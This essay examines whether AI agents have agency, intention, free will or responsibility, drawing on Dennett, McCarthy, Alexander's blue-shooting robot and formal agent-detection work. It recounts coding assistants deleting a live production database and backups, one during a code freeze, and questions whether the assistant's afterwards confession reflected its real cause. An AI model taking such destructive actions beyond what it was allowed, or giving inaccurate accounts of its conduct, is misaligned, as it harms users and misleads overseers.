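# Why an AI system that acts like an agent may still lack free will, intentions or responsibility

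## Agency, intention, free will and responsibility are separate questions

Artificial agents are computer systems that act on their surroundings to carry out a task. Examples include a chess program, a delivery robot and a language model with access to a company's files. People describe these systems as they would describe human beings, saying that a system wanted something, decided on a plan, could have picked a better one and deserves blame for the result. These descriptions raise questions about agency, intention, free will and moral responsibility, which philosophers treat as separate subjects, each with its own test.

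A case from April 2026 raises all four questions. Jer Crane founded PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. He was using Cursor, a coding assistant that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Claude is a large language model, a neural network that developers train to predict text and can connect to tools so that it carries out tasks. According to Crane's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the assistant deleted the company's production database and its backups with a single call to the cloud provider, Railway. The outage lasted 30 hours and reservations and customer records disappeared, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Crane then asked the assistant why it had done this, and Tom's Guide took the headline of its article, *'I guessed instead of verifying'*,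 from the reply.

(There was a precedent. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, reported that an agent from the company Replit had deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software, and had then apologised.)

### Four questions about the deletion

In the loosest sense, an agent is anything that brings about a change. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders define agents so broadly that, as they acknowledge, a man and an earthquake both qualify. Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, objects that "agent" then means little more than "cause". In a narrower sense, agency is the capacity to act in pursuit of goals, rather than only move when pushed or triggered. The assistant looked like an agent in this narrower sense because it took on a task, issued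 commands and produced reasons. This is apparent agency, meaning behaviour that looks to an observer like the pursuit of goals, whatever produces it.

Even if the assistant had a goal, it may not have intended to wipe out the data. An intention is a state of being settled on doing something, which guides later planning and action, and pursuing a goal often has results that nobody was settled on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* gives the example of someone who turns on a light and thereby alerts a burglar. On one influential view, this is a single event, intentional as turning on the light and unintentional as alerting the burglar. If "I guessed instead of verifying" is accurate, the deletion may be similar, intentional as running the command and unintentional as destroying the live data. But that sentence may not be accurate. The model generated it afterwards, in reply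 to a question, and a system trained on a great deal of human text could produce a fitting confession whether or not it matched what had caused the command.

Free will is the capacity to choose between courses of action and control which one happens, though theories differ on what this requires. Having an intention is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) describes Luke, whose agoraphobia makes it impossible for him even to choose to go outside. Luke may stay at home deliberately, even though he could not have chosen otherwise.

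Someone is morally responsible for an action if they are a fitting target of praise or blame for it. Acting freely doesn't guarantee moral responsibility. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, a person flips a switch and causes an explosion that they had no reason to expect. Even if they flipped the switch freely, blaming them for the explosion would seem misplaced.

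### A sleepwalker, a dog, a child and a bank clerk

The same distinctions apply to people. A sleepwalker who goes downstairs, opens the front door and knocks over a neighbour makes movements that would look purposeful on film. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, contrasts this sort of harm with a premeditated crime, which judges attribute to the person's free will, unlike the sleepwalker's accident. Some rudimentary goal may guide the sleepwalker's movements, but they don't show that he meant to hurt the neighbour.

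A dog that takes a sausage from the table is a better candidate for agency, since it is after the sausage and adjusts its route to get it. Whether it has intentions is disputed. The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that beliefs and desires require language, which would rule dogs out. Others ascribe beliefs and desires to animals wherever that best explains their behavior. There is much less dispute about blame. An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on free will points out that some animals pursue goals without any awareness of the moral implications of what they do, or any capacity to reflect on their alternatives. An owner may scold the dog to change what it does next time, but having that reason to scold it does not make the dog guilty.

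A three-year-old who pushes her brother off a chair probably means to push him, and on many views she could have chosen not to. People still don't hold her responsible as they would an adult, because she doesn't yet have the abilities that responsibility requires.

Suppose a robber points a gun at a bank clerk and she opens the safe, knowing what she is doing and carrying out each step on purpose. Moritz Schlick, writing in 1930, would have called her unfree, since he defined freedom as the absence of compulsion and gave force "at the point of a gun" as an example of compulsion. A philosopher who measures freedom by the options open to a person could disagree, because the clerk could have refused and risked being shot. On that account she chose freely, but the threat excuses her choice. Under either account, her competence and clear intention are not enough to make her to blame for the missing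 money.

### Determinism and the positions on free will

One argument that the assistant could not have chosen otherwise is that it is a program, and a program does what its code makes it do. This argument appeals to determinism, the thesis that a system's state at one time, together with the laws or rules that govern it, fixes everything it does later. Philosophers have worried for over two thousand years about what the same thesis would mean for human beings.

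Peter van Inwagen's Consequence Argument is that if determinism is true, everything people do follows from the remote past and the laws of nature. Neither is up to anyone, so what follows from them, including what people do now, is not up to anyone either.

Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true, and incompatibilism denies this. Hobbes, Hume and other early compatibilists held that the opposite of freedom is constraint. On their view, a person could have done otherwise if she would have done so had she chosen to, and a person in a deterministic world can pass that test. But Luke, who is unable to choose to go outside, also passes it, because he would have gone outside if he had chosen to. Incompatibilists prefer a stricter test, which asks whether a different decision was still possible with everything up to the moment of decision held fixed. No one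 can pass this test if determinism is true. David Lewis and other compatibilists answer that free will doesn't require passing the stricter test, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, they then need an account of ability that distinguishes Luke from everyone else.

Some compatibilists don't require alternative possibilities, meaning courses of action open to an agent at the time of choice. In 1969, Harry Frankfurt imagined a case in which Black wants Jones to do something and will interfere with Jones's thinking if Jones shows signs of deciding against it. Jones does it for his own reasons, and Black never steps in. It seems that Jones could not have done otherwise but is still responsible. Critics ask how Black can know in advance what Jones will decide. If some earlier sign guarantees the decision, the story has assumed determinism, and an incompatibilist won't grant that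 Jones is responsible. If nothing guarantees it, Jones had an alternative after all.

Libertarianism, which here is unrelated to the political doctrine, is the view that free will exists and requires indeterminism. A persistent difficulty for this view is luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* illustrates the problem with a thief who decides to steal, although until that instant there was a chance that she would decide against it. There could then be a world exactly like hers up to the decision in which she decides not to steal. Nothing about her beforehand explains the difference, so it is hard to see how the difference could be her doing. Libertarians have replies, but the difficulty gives reason to doubt that adding a source of randomness to a program would make it free.

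Free-will scepticism is the view that nobody has free will, at least not the kind that would make people deserve blame. Older sceptics based this on determinism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018), many current sceptics think indeterminism would not give people this kind of free will either. They deny that people deserve blame simply for having done wrong, but they can still ask wrongdoers to explain themselves and restrain them to protect others.

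*The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, asked English-speaking philosophers around the world for their views on free will. Of the 1,758 who responded to the question, 59.16% accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 18.83% libertarianism and 11.21% no free will, according to PhilPapers' *Free will*. Most of the others were undecided, combined several views or rejected the choice. Although a poll cannot show who is right, the argument "the program is deterministic, so it cannot choose freely" assumes that determinism rules out free will, which most respondents reject or lean towards rejecting. Compatibilists need not conclude that programs have free will. They can think, for example, that a thermostat lacks it for some reason other than determinism.

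### What responsibility requires

"Responsible" has at least three senses, and who or what was responsible for the deletion depends on which one is meant. Causal responsibility means only having brought something about, as a storm can bring about an outage. The assistant's command caused the loss, but so did Railway's set-up, which let one call delete the backups along with the database, as Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports.

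The law decides what people must answer for, and it can hold them responsible for things they did not intend. *Philosophy of action applied to ethics and law* (Hornsby, 1998) mentions recklessness, negligence and strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. The law also decides who or what can have rights and duties. A corporation owns property and makes contracts in its own name, while a child has rights but generally cannot make a contract. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) uses such cases to separate legal from moral agency. A legislature could therefore give an AI system some legal standing, much as legislatures have done with companies, without deciding whether the system is a moral agent.

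Moral responsibility is usually thought to require both control and knowledge. Free will bears on the control condition. To illustrate the knowledge condition, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes John, who presses a button on a gym wall and starts a treadmill with Mary standing on it. She falls and breaks an arm. To be blameworthy, John would have to be aware of what he was doing, of the features that made it wrong, of its likely consequences and perhaps of some permissible alternative, though philosophers disagree about the last requirement. If he took the button for a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. He may lose it if his ignorance was his own fault, for example because he threw away the instruction booklet unread or ignored the warning sign above the button.

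"I guessed instead of verifying" reads like an admission of that second kind of fault. It would be one from a human engineer, who knows to check before deleting things and is able to do so. Blaming the assistant in the same way would require showing that it met the conditions of responsibility when it failed to check, and the sentence alone can't show that. The people who gave the assistant the power to delete a live database, or who built a service that let the same command delete the backups, could also be culpable for failing to check.

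### From behaviour to blame

People reason from what an AI system does to blaming it roughly as follows. Each step after the first needs a further premise, shown in brackets.

1. The system behaves like an agent: it works towards goals, weighs options and gives reasons.
2. So it is an agent. (Whatever behaves in this way really is pursuing goals.)
3. So it intended what it did. (It was settled on this very result, rather than on something else that led to it.)
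4. So it did it of its own free will. (It had the control, and whatever alternatives, that the correct theory of free will demands.)
5. So it is morally responsible. (It knew what it was doing and why that mattered, or was at fault for not knowing, and it had no excuse.)

Views already differ at step 2. Daniel Dennett holds that it is enough if we can predict a system well enough by treating it as rational, with beliefs and desires. Realists also require the right internal states. Another group ties agency to living things that maintain themselves. Fourie cites two of its members, Barandiaran and Almendros, who conclude that current language models are not agents. A few philosophers deny that responsibility requires free will, and they could try to argue directly from step 3 to step 5.

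The steps feel like a single step because they usually go together in familiar cases. O'Brien observes in *Intentional agency* that the intentional agents people consider are usually also persons or moral agents. With an ordinary adult colleague, the bracketed premises nearly always hold and nobody bothers to state them. With an AI system, each premise needs its own evidence. A missing premise leaves the conclusion unsupported but doesn't show that it is false. A system could be responsible even if its behaviour alone was a poor reason for thinking so.

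### Written code and trained networks

How a system came to behave as it does bears on several of those premises. In a hand-written program, a programmer states the rules. If a robot stops at red lights, some line of its code connects red with stopping, and an engineer can find and change that line. In a trained network, developers write the learning procedure and choose the examples, and the procedure then adjusts a very large set of numbers until the outputs are good enough. Nobody writes the resulting rules, and they are hard to work out from the numbers. List similarly distinguishes symbolic AI, which uses logic to process explicit symbols, from systems such as neural networks, whose inner workings have no built-in symbolic interpretation. A trained network can still be deterministic, because the same numbers, input and settings in principle give the same result. Even the randomness in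 a language model's choice of words normally comes from a formula that a computer can repeat. Both kinds of machine can therefore be examples of engineered determinism, where a designer wrote or trained the process that fixes what the machine does. They differ in what the designer could foresee. A programmer can usually work out everything a ten-line program will do, whereas the people who trained Claude Opus 4.6 wrote no instruction to delete PocketOS's database.

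## A robot programmed to shoot at blue objects

*The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), a post by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander on the discussion site LessWrong, describes an imaginary robot with a camera, a laser and a simple program. The robot rolls forward a set distance, sweeps the camera across the scene and measures the red, green and blue in the image. If the blue passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires its laser at the blue area and carries on.

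Someone watching the robot would say it is trying to destroy blue things, and could easily think of a reason. It might be a surgical robot destroying cancer cells that a doctor has dyed blue, or a robot that the Department of Homeland Security built to fight terrorists who wear blue uniforms. Alexander thinks the robot has no such goal, and he argues for this by imagining it in different surroundings.

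### The hologram and the lens

Suppose the robot enters a room where a grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object. Destroying the projector would get rid of the blue. But grey doesn't pass the threshold, so the robot fires at the hologram, and the beam goes through it. The robot does the same on every later visit.

Next, someone fits the robot with a lens that inverts colours, so that yellow objects register as blue. A machine with the goal of removing blue objects would have a reason to keep the lens off, or to compensate by shooting at whatever now looked yellow. The robot does neither, because its program contains nothing about lenses, and it starts shooting at yellow objects.

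Alexander also imagines giving the robot a side module with human-level intelligence. The module can watch what the robot does, but it cannot read the code or control the robot. From watching, it would mistakenly conclude that it was shooting because it wanted to rid the world of blue. Teaching it how holograms work would not change the robot's behavior, since the module cannot control the laser. Once the lens was on, it would know that it was shooting yellow objects, and it might be horrified and wonder what had happened to its willpower.

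Alexander concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". A utility-maximiser chooses the action it expects to produce the most of what it values, whereas this robot only runs its code. An observer could try to defend the claim that the robot has a goal by making the goal more complicated, for example "minimise whatever currently registers as blue, except holograms". Alexander compares this to overfitting a curve by adjusting a formula until it matches every past data point. The Department of Homeland Security may well have had a goal, but he thinks assigning that goal to the robot confuses levels.

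One commenter on the post disagreed, arguing from control theory, the study of systems that hold some quantity near a target. On this view, the robot uses its laser to bring the number of blue objects down to a target of zero. A hologram is a disturbance that the system can't handle, but that doesn't show that it had no target. Alexander replied by describing a different robot that really has the goal of killing terrorists. If a hacker tried to reprogram it to make cars, it would resist, because this would leave more terrorists alive. He wanted to keep the word "goal" for something that stable, but allowed that the blue-shooting robot has goals in the commenter's weaker sense. His standard is demanding, though, because people often let friends talk them out of plans that they really had.

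### Whether people are like the robot

The post opened a series, and Alexander's main subject was human beings. He suggested that people might also be behaviour-executors, who act from a collection of separate tendencies and infer their goals from what they do. They would then be puzzled when they failed to pursue those goals, as the side module was. Later in the series he gave the example of a man who is sure that there are no ghosts but feels uneasy in a haunted house. If the man had a single stored belief about ghosts, it would have to change when he went from a lecture hall to the house. Alexander thought it more likely that the two places set off different reactions.

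Some human behaviour does fit this description, but *Tendencies in reflective equilibrium*, which ended the series, gives a good example of something the robot can't do. Asked for a fair sentence for a homeless man who steals $1,000, Bob says ten years. Later, when he has forgotten the question, he gives five years to a hedge fund manager who steals $1,000,000. If someone shows him both answers, he will probably say that he must have been prejudiced, and give the larger theft the longer sentence. Alexander doesn't want to call the formula behind Bob's original answers a preference, because Bob would be horrified by it and would have it removed if he could. He thinks the nearest thing to a preference is a tendency that survives this sort of reflection, though even that won't automatically motivate anyone.

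A record of the robot's past shots would not affect its next one. By contrast, a woman who wants to get rid of a wasps' nest will stop spraying if she finds that she has been hitting its reflection in a window. She may then fetch a ladder or call a pest controller, and if she learns that the wasps are harmless, she may reconsider whether she wants the nest gone. The robot's program does not provide for correcting a mistake, changing a plan or questioning a goal.

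The analogy works only when a person's reflection, like the robot's side module, has no effect on what they do. That may be true of the man in the haunted house, but Bob's reflection changes the sentence he gives. Running on code doesn't explain the difference between the robot and Bob, because a programmer could add code that checks whether the blue patch is still there after a shot and, if so, searches for its source. The modified robot would destroy the projector and would be just as deterministic as the original.

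### Dennett's three stances

Would the improved robot have a goal? Dennett's way of answering does not involve looking for the goal in the code. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. In the physical stance, the observer works out what the thing is made of and applies the laws of physics. A cook does this in a rough way when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In the design stance, the observer assumes that the thing will work as its designer meant it to. The owner of an alarm clock knows when it will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. (If someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, the owner has to go back to physics.)

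The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to satisfy those desires. This works well for predicting a chess opponent, who may have dozens of legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen reasonable ones.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) presents the intentional stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what the system is really like. Dennett's own claim in 1981 was much stronger. He held that if the strategy predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in quantity, then the system really does have beliefs and desires, because there is nothing more to having them. (List puts it more cautiously, and counts the usefulness of describing a system as an agent as good evidence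 that it is one.)

Dennett avoids attributing beliefs and desires to too many things by requiring that the attribution add predictive power. Someone could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and the lectern will stay put. But this adds no predictive power, because we already knew that the lectern wouldn't move and made up the desire to match.

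Robert Nozick raised the opposite problem. Martians who were good enough at physics could predict every human movement from subatomic particles without mentioning beliefs, so from their point of view people might seem to have none. Dennett replies that these Martians would be missing a real pattern, which exists whether or not anyone needs it for making predictions. If they watched a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, they could predict the exact motion of his fingers on the telephone, but they would not see that countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have had the same effect on the market.

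Dennett's simplest example is the thermostat. One can say that it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer, but he admits that this gives it too much credit, since it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to different equipment. He then imagines giving it an eye that can spot shivering people, an ear for complaints, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also buys its own fuel and checks the weather stripping. Each addition makes the device harder to use for another job, until its inner states could hardly be about anything except the temperature of this room. Dennett sees no magic moment at which real beliefs appear, and he places human beings very much further along the same scale.

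With a colour-inverting lens, Alexander's robot fires at yellow objects instead of blue ones, but its machinery runs exactly as before, as with the thermostat and the train. Very little inside the robot is therefore about blue, and Dennett could agree with Alexander that "it wants to rid the world of blue" is a poor description of it. They differ over what a better robot would need. Alexander faults the robot partly because its program contains only a rule for firing. Dennett doesn't think each belief or desire has to be a separate item in the machinery. He thinks some version of the theory that they are separate items is probably true of human brains, but that people would still have beliefs if it weren't.

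### What would count as robust behaviour

On Dennett's view, sufficiently robust behaviour settles whether a system has beliefs and desires. The system would presumably have intentions too if the best way to predict its behaviour included attributing to it plans that it stuck to and adjusted. The predictions have to hold in situations that played no part in forming them, because the robot can shoot a thousand blue cans in familiar conditions without anyone learning why. The system also has to register a change in its surroundings and respond in a way that still serves the same end.

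*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* adds the further condition that a desire should unite behaviours that no single mechanism explains. A hungry animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and no single chemical mechanism is likely to cover all of these behaviours and nothing else. Mentioning the animal's desire for food explains what they have in common, whereas physiology would treat them separately. A simple thermostat and the blue-shooting robot both do badly by this standard, because a single mechanism accounts for everything each one does.

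Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, propose a causal definition of an agent that depends on whether a system would adapt if its actions came to have different effects. The LessWrong post *discovering agents* quotes their thermostat example. If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on in the cold, so the thermostat isn't an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Similarly, if someone swapped a blue-shooting robot's laser for a can of blue paint, the robot would go on spraying, while its designers would have rewritten the program. This supports Alexander's view that the goal belonged to the Department.

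A robot that smashed the projector, wiped the lens clean and tried ramming when its laser failed would do much better on all of these measures. If it also did such things in rooms its makers had not anticipated, Dennett would have little reason to deny that it wanted the blue gone. The objection that it was only following its code would not persuade him, since the Martians could similarly say that people are only following the laws of physics.

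### A robot that plans but behaves the same

The computer engineer Wei Dai, commenting on Alexander's post, described a robot that behaves just like the original but works differently inside. It represents the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will turn another colour, and ranks outcomes with blue cells as worse. So it calculates that shooting is best. It would fire at the hologram every time because its model of the world cannot represent projectors.

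Unlike Alexander's robot, this one has something in its program that looks very much like a goal. The hologram test therefore can't show on its own that a machine has no goal, because the machine may have one together with a bad picture of the world. Alexander can be confident about his robot only because he stipulated its code. (Whether comparing options before acting amounts to choosing is a separate question, which chess programs raise more clearly.)

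Dai asked what his robot "actually wants", given that the world isn't really a grid of coloured cells. Another commenter replied that neither people nor the robot need worry about this. People care what they really want, he argued, because they have extra structure that the robot lacks, and one can put the question to that structure. His own answer would be that he had some guesses but would like to defer to a smarter version of himself. Someone else then imagined a robot that gave a similarly thoughtful answer and went back to shooting blue objects. Its answer would be weak evidence of what it wanted, because nothing connected the answer to the laser. The same doubt applies to the coding assistant's "I guessed instead of verifying", unless whatever produced that sentence also affects what the assistant does next time.

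In *An algorithm with preferences* (2017), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong used Alexander's robot to distinguish what a system does (its output), what it is (its algorithm) and what it wants. What it wants is an interpretation that someone builds from its behaviour, and perhaps also from its algorithm. Some programs make this easy because they have a separate part that specifies the goal. A route planner, for instance, takes a destination as input. Dai's robot has such a part, its ranking of outcomes. Alexander's robot doesn't, so anyone who says what it wants has to split one fixed program into a goal and a method of pursuing it.

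There are always several ways to do this, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved. They write π for a policy, a full specification of what a system does in every situation. A reward function R scores the possible actions, and a planner p turns the scores into a policy, so that p(R) = π. An observer who knows π perfectly still has to work out both p and R. Applied to the blue-shooting robot, their proof gives at least these possibilities:

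- The robot always takes the action with the highest score, and R gives 1 to whatever it in fact does and 0 to everything else.
- The robot always takes the action with the lowest score, and R is the same function with a minus sign in front.
- The robot pays no attention to scores, and R is zero everywhere.

The robot could love firing at blue, or hate it and be perfectly self-defeating, or want nothing at all, and it would fire exactly the same shots. Further observation can't help, since the observer already knows everything the robot would do. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work either, because these odd pairs of goals and ways of making decisions are among the simplest available, and the pair that people would find reasonable is more complicated.

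Their paper is about inferring what human beings want, so the problem isn't specific to machines. To infer a goal from behaviour, an observer has to add an assumption about what sensible behaviour looks like, and that assumption doesn't come from the behaviour. Dennett makes such an assumption openly: he starts by treating the system as perfectly rational and lowers his estimate of its rationality only as far as its conduct requires, which rules out the self-defeating robot from the beginning.

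### Weighing a goal against a fixed rule

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They describe a system as a device when they give a rule that leads from its inputs to its outputs, and as an agent when they give a goal and assume that it mostly acts well in pursuit of it. An observer starts with a probability of one half for each description and then uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. Because the starting probabilities are equal, they cancel out:

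P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Alexander's robot can illustrate this with invented numbers. The robot enters the hologram room three times and fires at the hologram each time. Assuming a machine with the goal of reducing blue would usually target the projector, each shot at the hologram has a probability of 0.1 under the goal hypothesis. Under the fixed rule "fire at whatever registers as blue", each shot has a probability of 0.99, which leaves a little room for malfunctions.

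- Goal: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001
- Rule: 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.970
- Probability of the goal: 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.970) ≈ 0.001

Three trials have lowered the probability of the goal hypothesis from one half to about one in a thousand. A thousand trials with ordinary blue cans would have left it at one half, because both hypotheses predict those shots equally well.

Orseau and colleagues' full version averages over many possible goals and many possible rules. They tested it on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device description, the triangle could react only to its last move and to whatever was in the cell ahead. Under the agent description, it wanted to reach one of the balloons and sometimes made mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device description by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight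 to the magenta balloon, they favoured the agent description by about 900 to one. They also favoured the agent description when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36. When the triangle turned each time it met a wall, the device description was favoured. As with Alexander's robot, a short rule explained its behaviour better than a goal did, in this case the goal of avoiding walls.

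### What the calculation cannot show

The result depends on which hypotheses the observer includes. The figure of 0.1 assumed that a machine with the goal of reducing blue would know about projectors. If it believed that the hologram was a solid object, it would fire almost every time, and the probability of the goal hypothesis would return to about one half. That hypothesis would become less probable over many visits if it also assumed that the machine learns from its failures. Observers can usually guess an animal's desires, such as food and safety, and infer its beliefs from them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that with language models both the goals and the beliefs are often uncertain. Orseau and colleagues had a similar difficulty when their triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. It looked more like a device than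 an agent until they allowed for agents that change their goals.

The result also depends on the observer. Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple. They contrast it with the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. That network plays well even without searching through future moves. Describing it mechanically would take a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short, so there is a strong reason to take the intentional stance toward the network even though it is entirely reactive. They call the resulting probability subjective because it reflects the observer's background knowledge and biases. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that any measurement of agency is relative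 to a frame of reference.

Dennett rejected the idea that something could be a believer for one observer and not for a cleverer one. If Nozick's Martians applied the test to human beings using a perfect physical model, they might well classify humans as devices. On Dennett's view, they would be overlooking a real pattern. A verdict of "device" is therefore strong evidence against a goal if attributing the goal led to false predictions, as it did in the hologram room, but much weaker evidence if the observer simply had a good mechanical description as well.

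The calculation also cannot distinguish Alexander's robot from Dai's, because they do the same things and so get the same score. If a goal has to be represented inside the system, finding it requires examining the system's internal workings. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) offers one way to do this. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which an agent has to act without seeing everything that matters. The paper proposes checking whether a system's internal workings are consistent with its holding beliefs about the hidden facts and acting optimally on them. This check doesn't require comparing how well each stance predicts.

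### A passer-by in a blue coat

Suppose Alexander's robot burns a passer-by wearing a blue coat. It didn't intend to hurt anyone, since nothing in it represents a person or even a coat. It is also hard to say that the robot chose to fire, because when the blue passes the threshold, the program has one instruction to carry out and nothing that weighs firing against not firing.

The blue-shooting robot lacks wants and decisions because its program is so simple, not because it is deterministic or because somebody designed it. Dennett's improved thermostat would also have a designer and could also run on deterministic code, but it would have far more going on inside that might count as wanting and deciding. The robot's simplicity also makes it fairly easy to say whom to blame, because whoever sent it out among people could have read the whole program in a minute and seen that it would shoot anyone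 in blue.

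## A chess program that compares moves and a table that stores them

Unlike Alexander's robot, a chess program has options to compare. It lists the legal moves in a position, works out what could follow from each and plays the one with the best score. This looks a lot like choosing. The usual objection is that the program is a machine that, given the same code and position, could not have played anything else. In *Possibility and Could-ness*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) expected someone to raise this objection as soon as he began writing about AI. He thought the problem was the word "could".

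### Choosing in two stages

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought that a chess program has a basic kind of free will even though it is deterministic. In *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, McCarthy (2002) split the mechanism behind an action into two stages. The system first works out which actions are available and what each would lead to. It then picks the action whose consequences it prefers, and does it.

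McCarthy stated the theory in situation calculus, a logical language for reasoning about actions. Result(a, s) stands for the situation that would follow if action a took place in situation s. Facts of this kind don't settle which action will take place, so together they describe a future that branches. For an actor with two options, a1 and a2, McCarthy added two formulas that do settle it:

- Choose(actor, a1, a2, s) = a1 if the actor prefers Result(a1, s) to Result(a2, s), and a2 otherwise
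- Occurs(Does(actor, Choose(actor, a1, a2, s)), s)

The Choose formula picks out the option with the preferred result, and the Occurs formula states that the actor takes that option.

His example is a man he calls greedy John. In situation S0, John can do A1, which would leave him with $2 million, or A2, which would leave him with $1 million. He prefers any situation in which he has more money, so he does A1. Nothing about this choice is random, but it depends on a comparison with Result(A2, S0), the situation A2 would have led to, which never comes about.

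McCarthy took this comparison to be the most basic feature of human free will, or "imitation free will if your philosophy forbids calling it real free will". He thought that people feel free because they can observe the stage at which they have identified their options. A chess program makes the comparison without having this feeling. McCarthy disagreed with Dennett's view that free will depends on complexity, and suggested that greedy John might be about as simple as a system with free will can get. But he excluded anything that reacts directly to its situation, such as a frog that flicks out its tongue when it sees a fly.

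### A table that plays the same moves

The usual program for noughts and crosses tries out the available moves before making one. The game has so few positions, though, that a programmer could store the right move for each of them in a table. The program would then look up the position and play the move it found there. An opponent could not tell the two programs apart, but McCarthy held that only the program that tries out moves has free will in his sense. What matters is the system's structure, and behaviour alone doesn't settle it. (Wei Dai's planning robot and Alexander's original differed in the same way.)

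The computer scientist Ken Thompson built chess programs that play endgames with five or fewer pieces from stored tables. He filled the tables by retrograde analysis, which means working backwards from positions where the game is over. The alternative moves were therefore compared by a program before the game began, and the program that plays only looks up the result.

Behaviour can be evidence even if it doesn't settle the matter. McCarthy proposed an experiment in which an ape pushes a lever left or right to knock a prize off a shelf. The prize bounces off six baffles and ends up with either the ape or a rival. The experimenter can set each baffle in two ways, which gives 64 possible settings. An ape could memorise the right answer for each setting it had seen, which would be like storing the answers in a table. But if it trained on 32 settings and then got the other 32 right without further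 trial and error, we could reasonably conclude that it was following the bounces in its head.

McCarthy made a similar inference about chess. A table for the full game would be far too large to build, so he conjectured that any successful program must look ahead. AlphaGo's policy network makes his conjecture less certain, because it rates moves directly, without searching or using a table of every position. McCarthy considered a looser version of his formulas, in which the actor prefers one action to another without comparing their results. The network might satisfy that version, but McCarthy doubted it was a good idea, because he could not see how to represent ordinary preferences between actions except as preferences between their results.

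List does not credit a chess computer with free will. He points out that one can describe it, without mentioning options or choice, as a system that goes from each board position to exactly one next position. He would call something a choice-making agent only if that explained its behaviour clearly better than other descriptions did. In effect, he describes the chess program as if it were the table. Nobody could write out that table for full chess, so the practical way to state the program's rule is that it plays the move that scores highest. List concedes in a footnote that a rule that has to mention the scoring may still involve choice. McCarthy seems right that the program really compares moves, but that doesn't mean the comparison has to be called free will.

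McCarthy also says that practice often replaces people's comparison of consequences with an automatic response. By his theory, a grandmaster who plays the first ten moves of an opening from memory is not using free will, which is awkward because most people would say that she chose those moves. A defender could reply that she can stop and think at any point, for instance if her opponent does something odd, while a program that only has a table can't.

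### "Could" in a planning algorithm

Yudkowsky's explanation of "could" starts from some of the earliest AI programs, which were simple planners. The programmer gives the planner a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. It can find a plan by collecting all the states it can reach from the start, then all the states it can reach from those, until the collection includes the goal. If it can get from San Jose to San Francisco, and from San Francisco to Berkeley, it marks Berkeley as reachable, whether or not it ever goes there. The planner has to treat its basic actions as reachable from the beginning, or it would have nothing to search through.

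Yudkowsky proposes that people express this label with the word "could". Saying that someone could break a window means that some action available to them, such as throwing a rock, would break it. The full form of "I could" is always "I could if I wanted".

A planner must examine actions that it will not take to find out which action is best. It calculates that X would follow if its output were A, and that Y would follow if its output were B. It can then rank Y above X and return B. Only one of the outputs it considers is the one it will give, and it cannot determine which until it has finished. Yudkowsky adds that nobody can save computing power by writing a decision algorithm that goes straight to the only output it can give. A program can look up a move in Thompson's tables without examining the alternatives only because another program has already examined them.

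On this account, a man could jump off a cliff even if it is physically impossible that he will. He can consider jumping, and he would fall if he chose to jump, but his brain is such that he will never choose it. Yudkowsky sees no contradiction between determinism and the range of options people find when they deliberate, because those options belong to their representation of the world. He thinks people see a contradiction because they take determinism to mean that every action except one is impossible.

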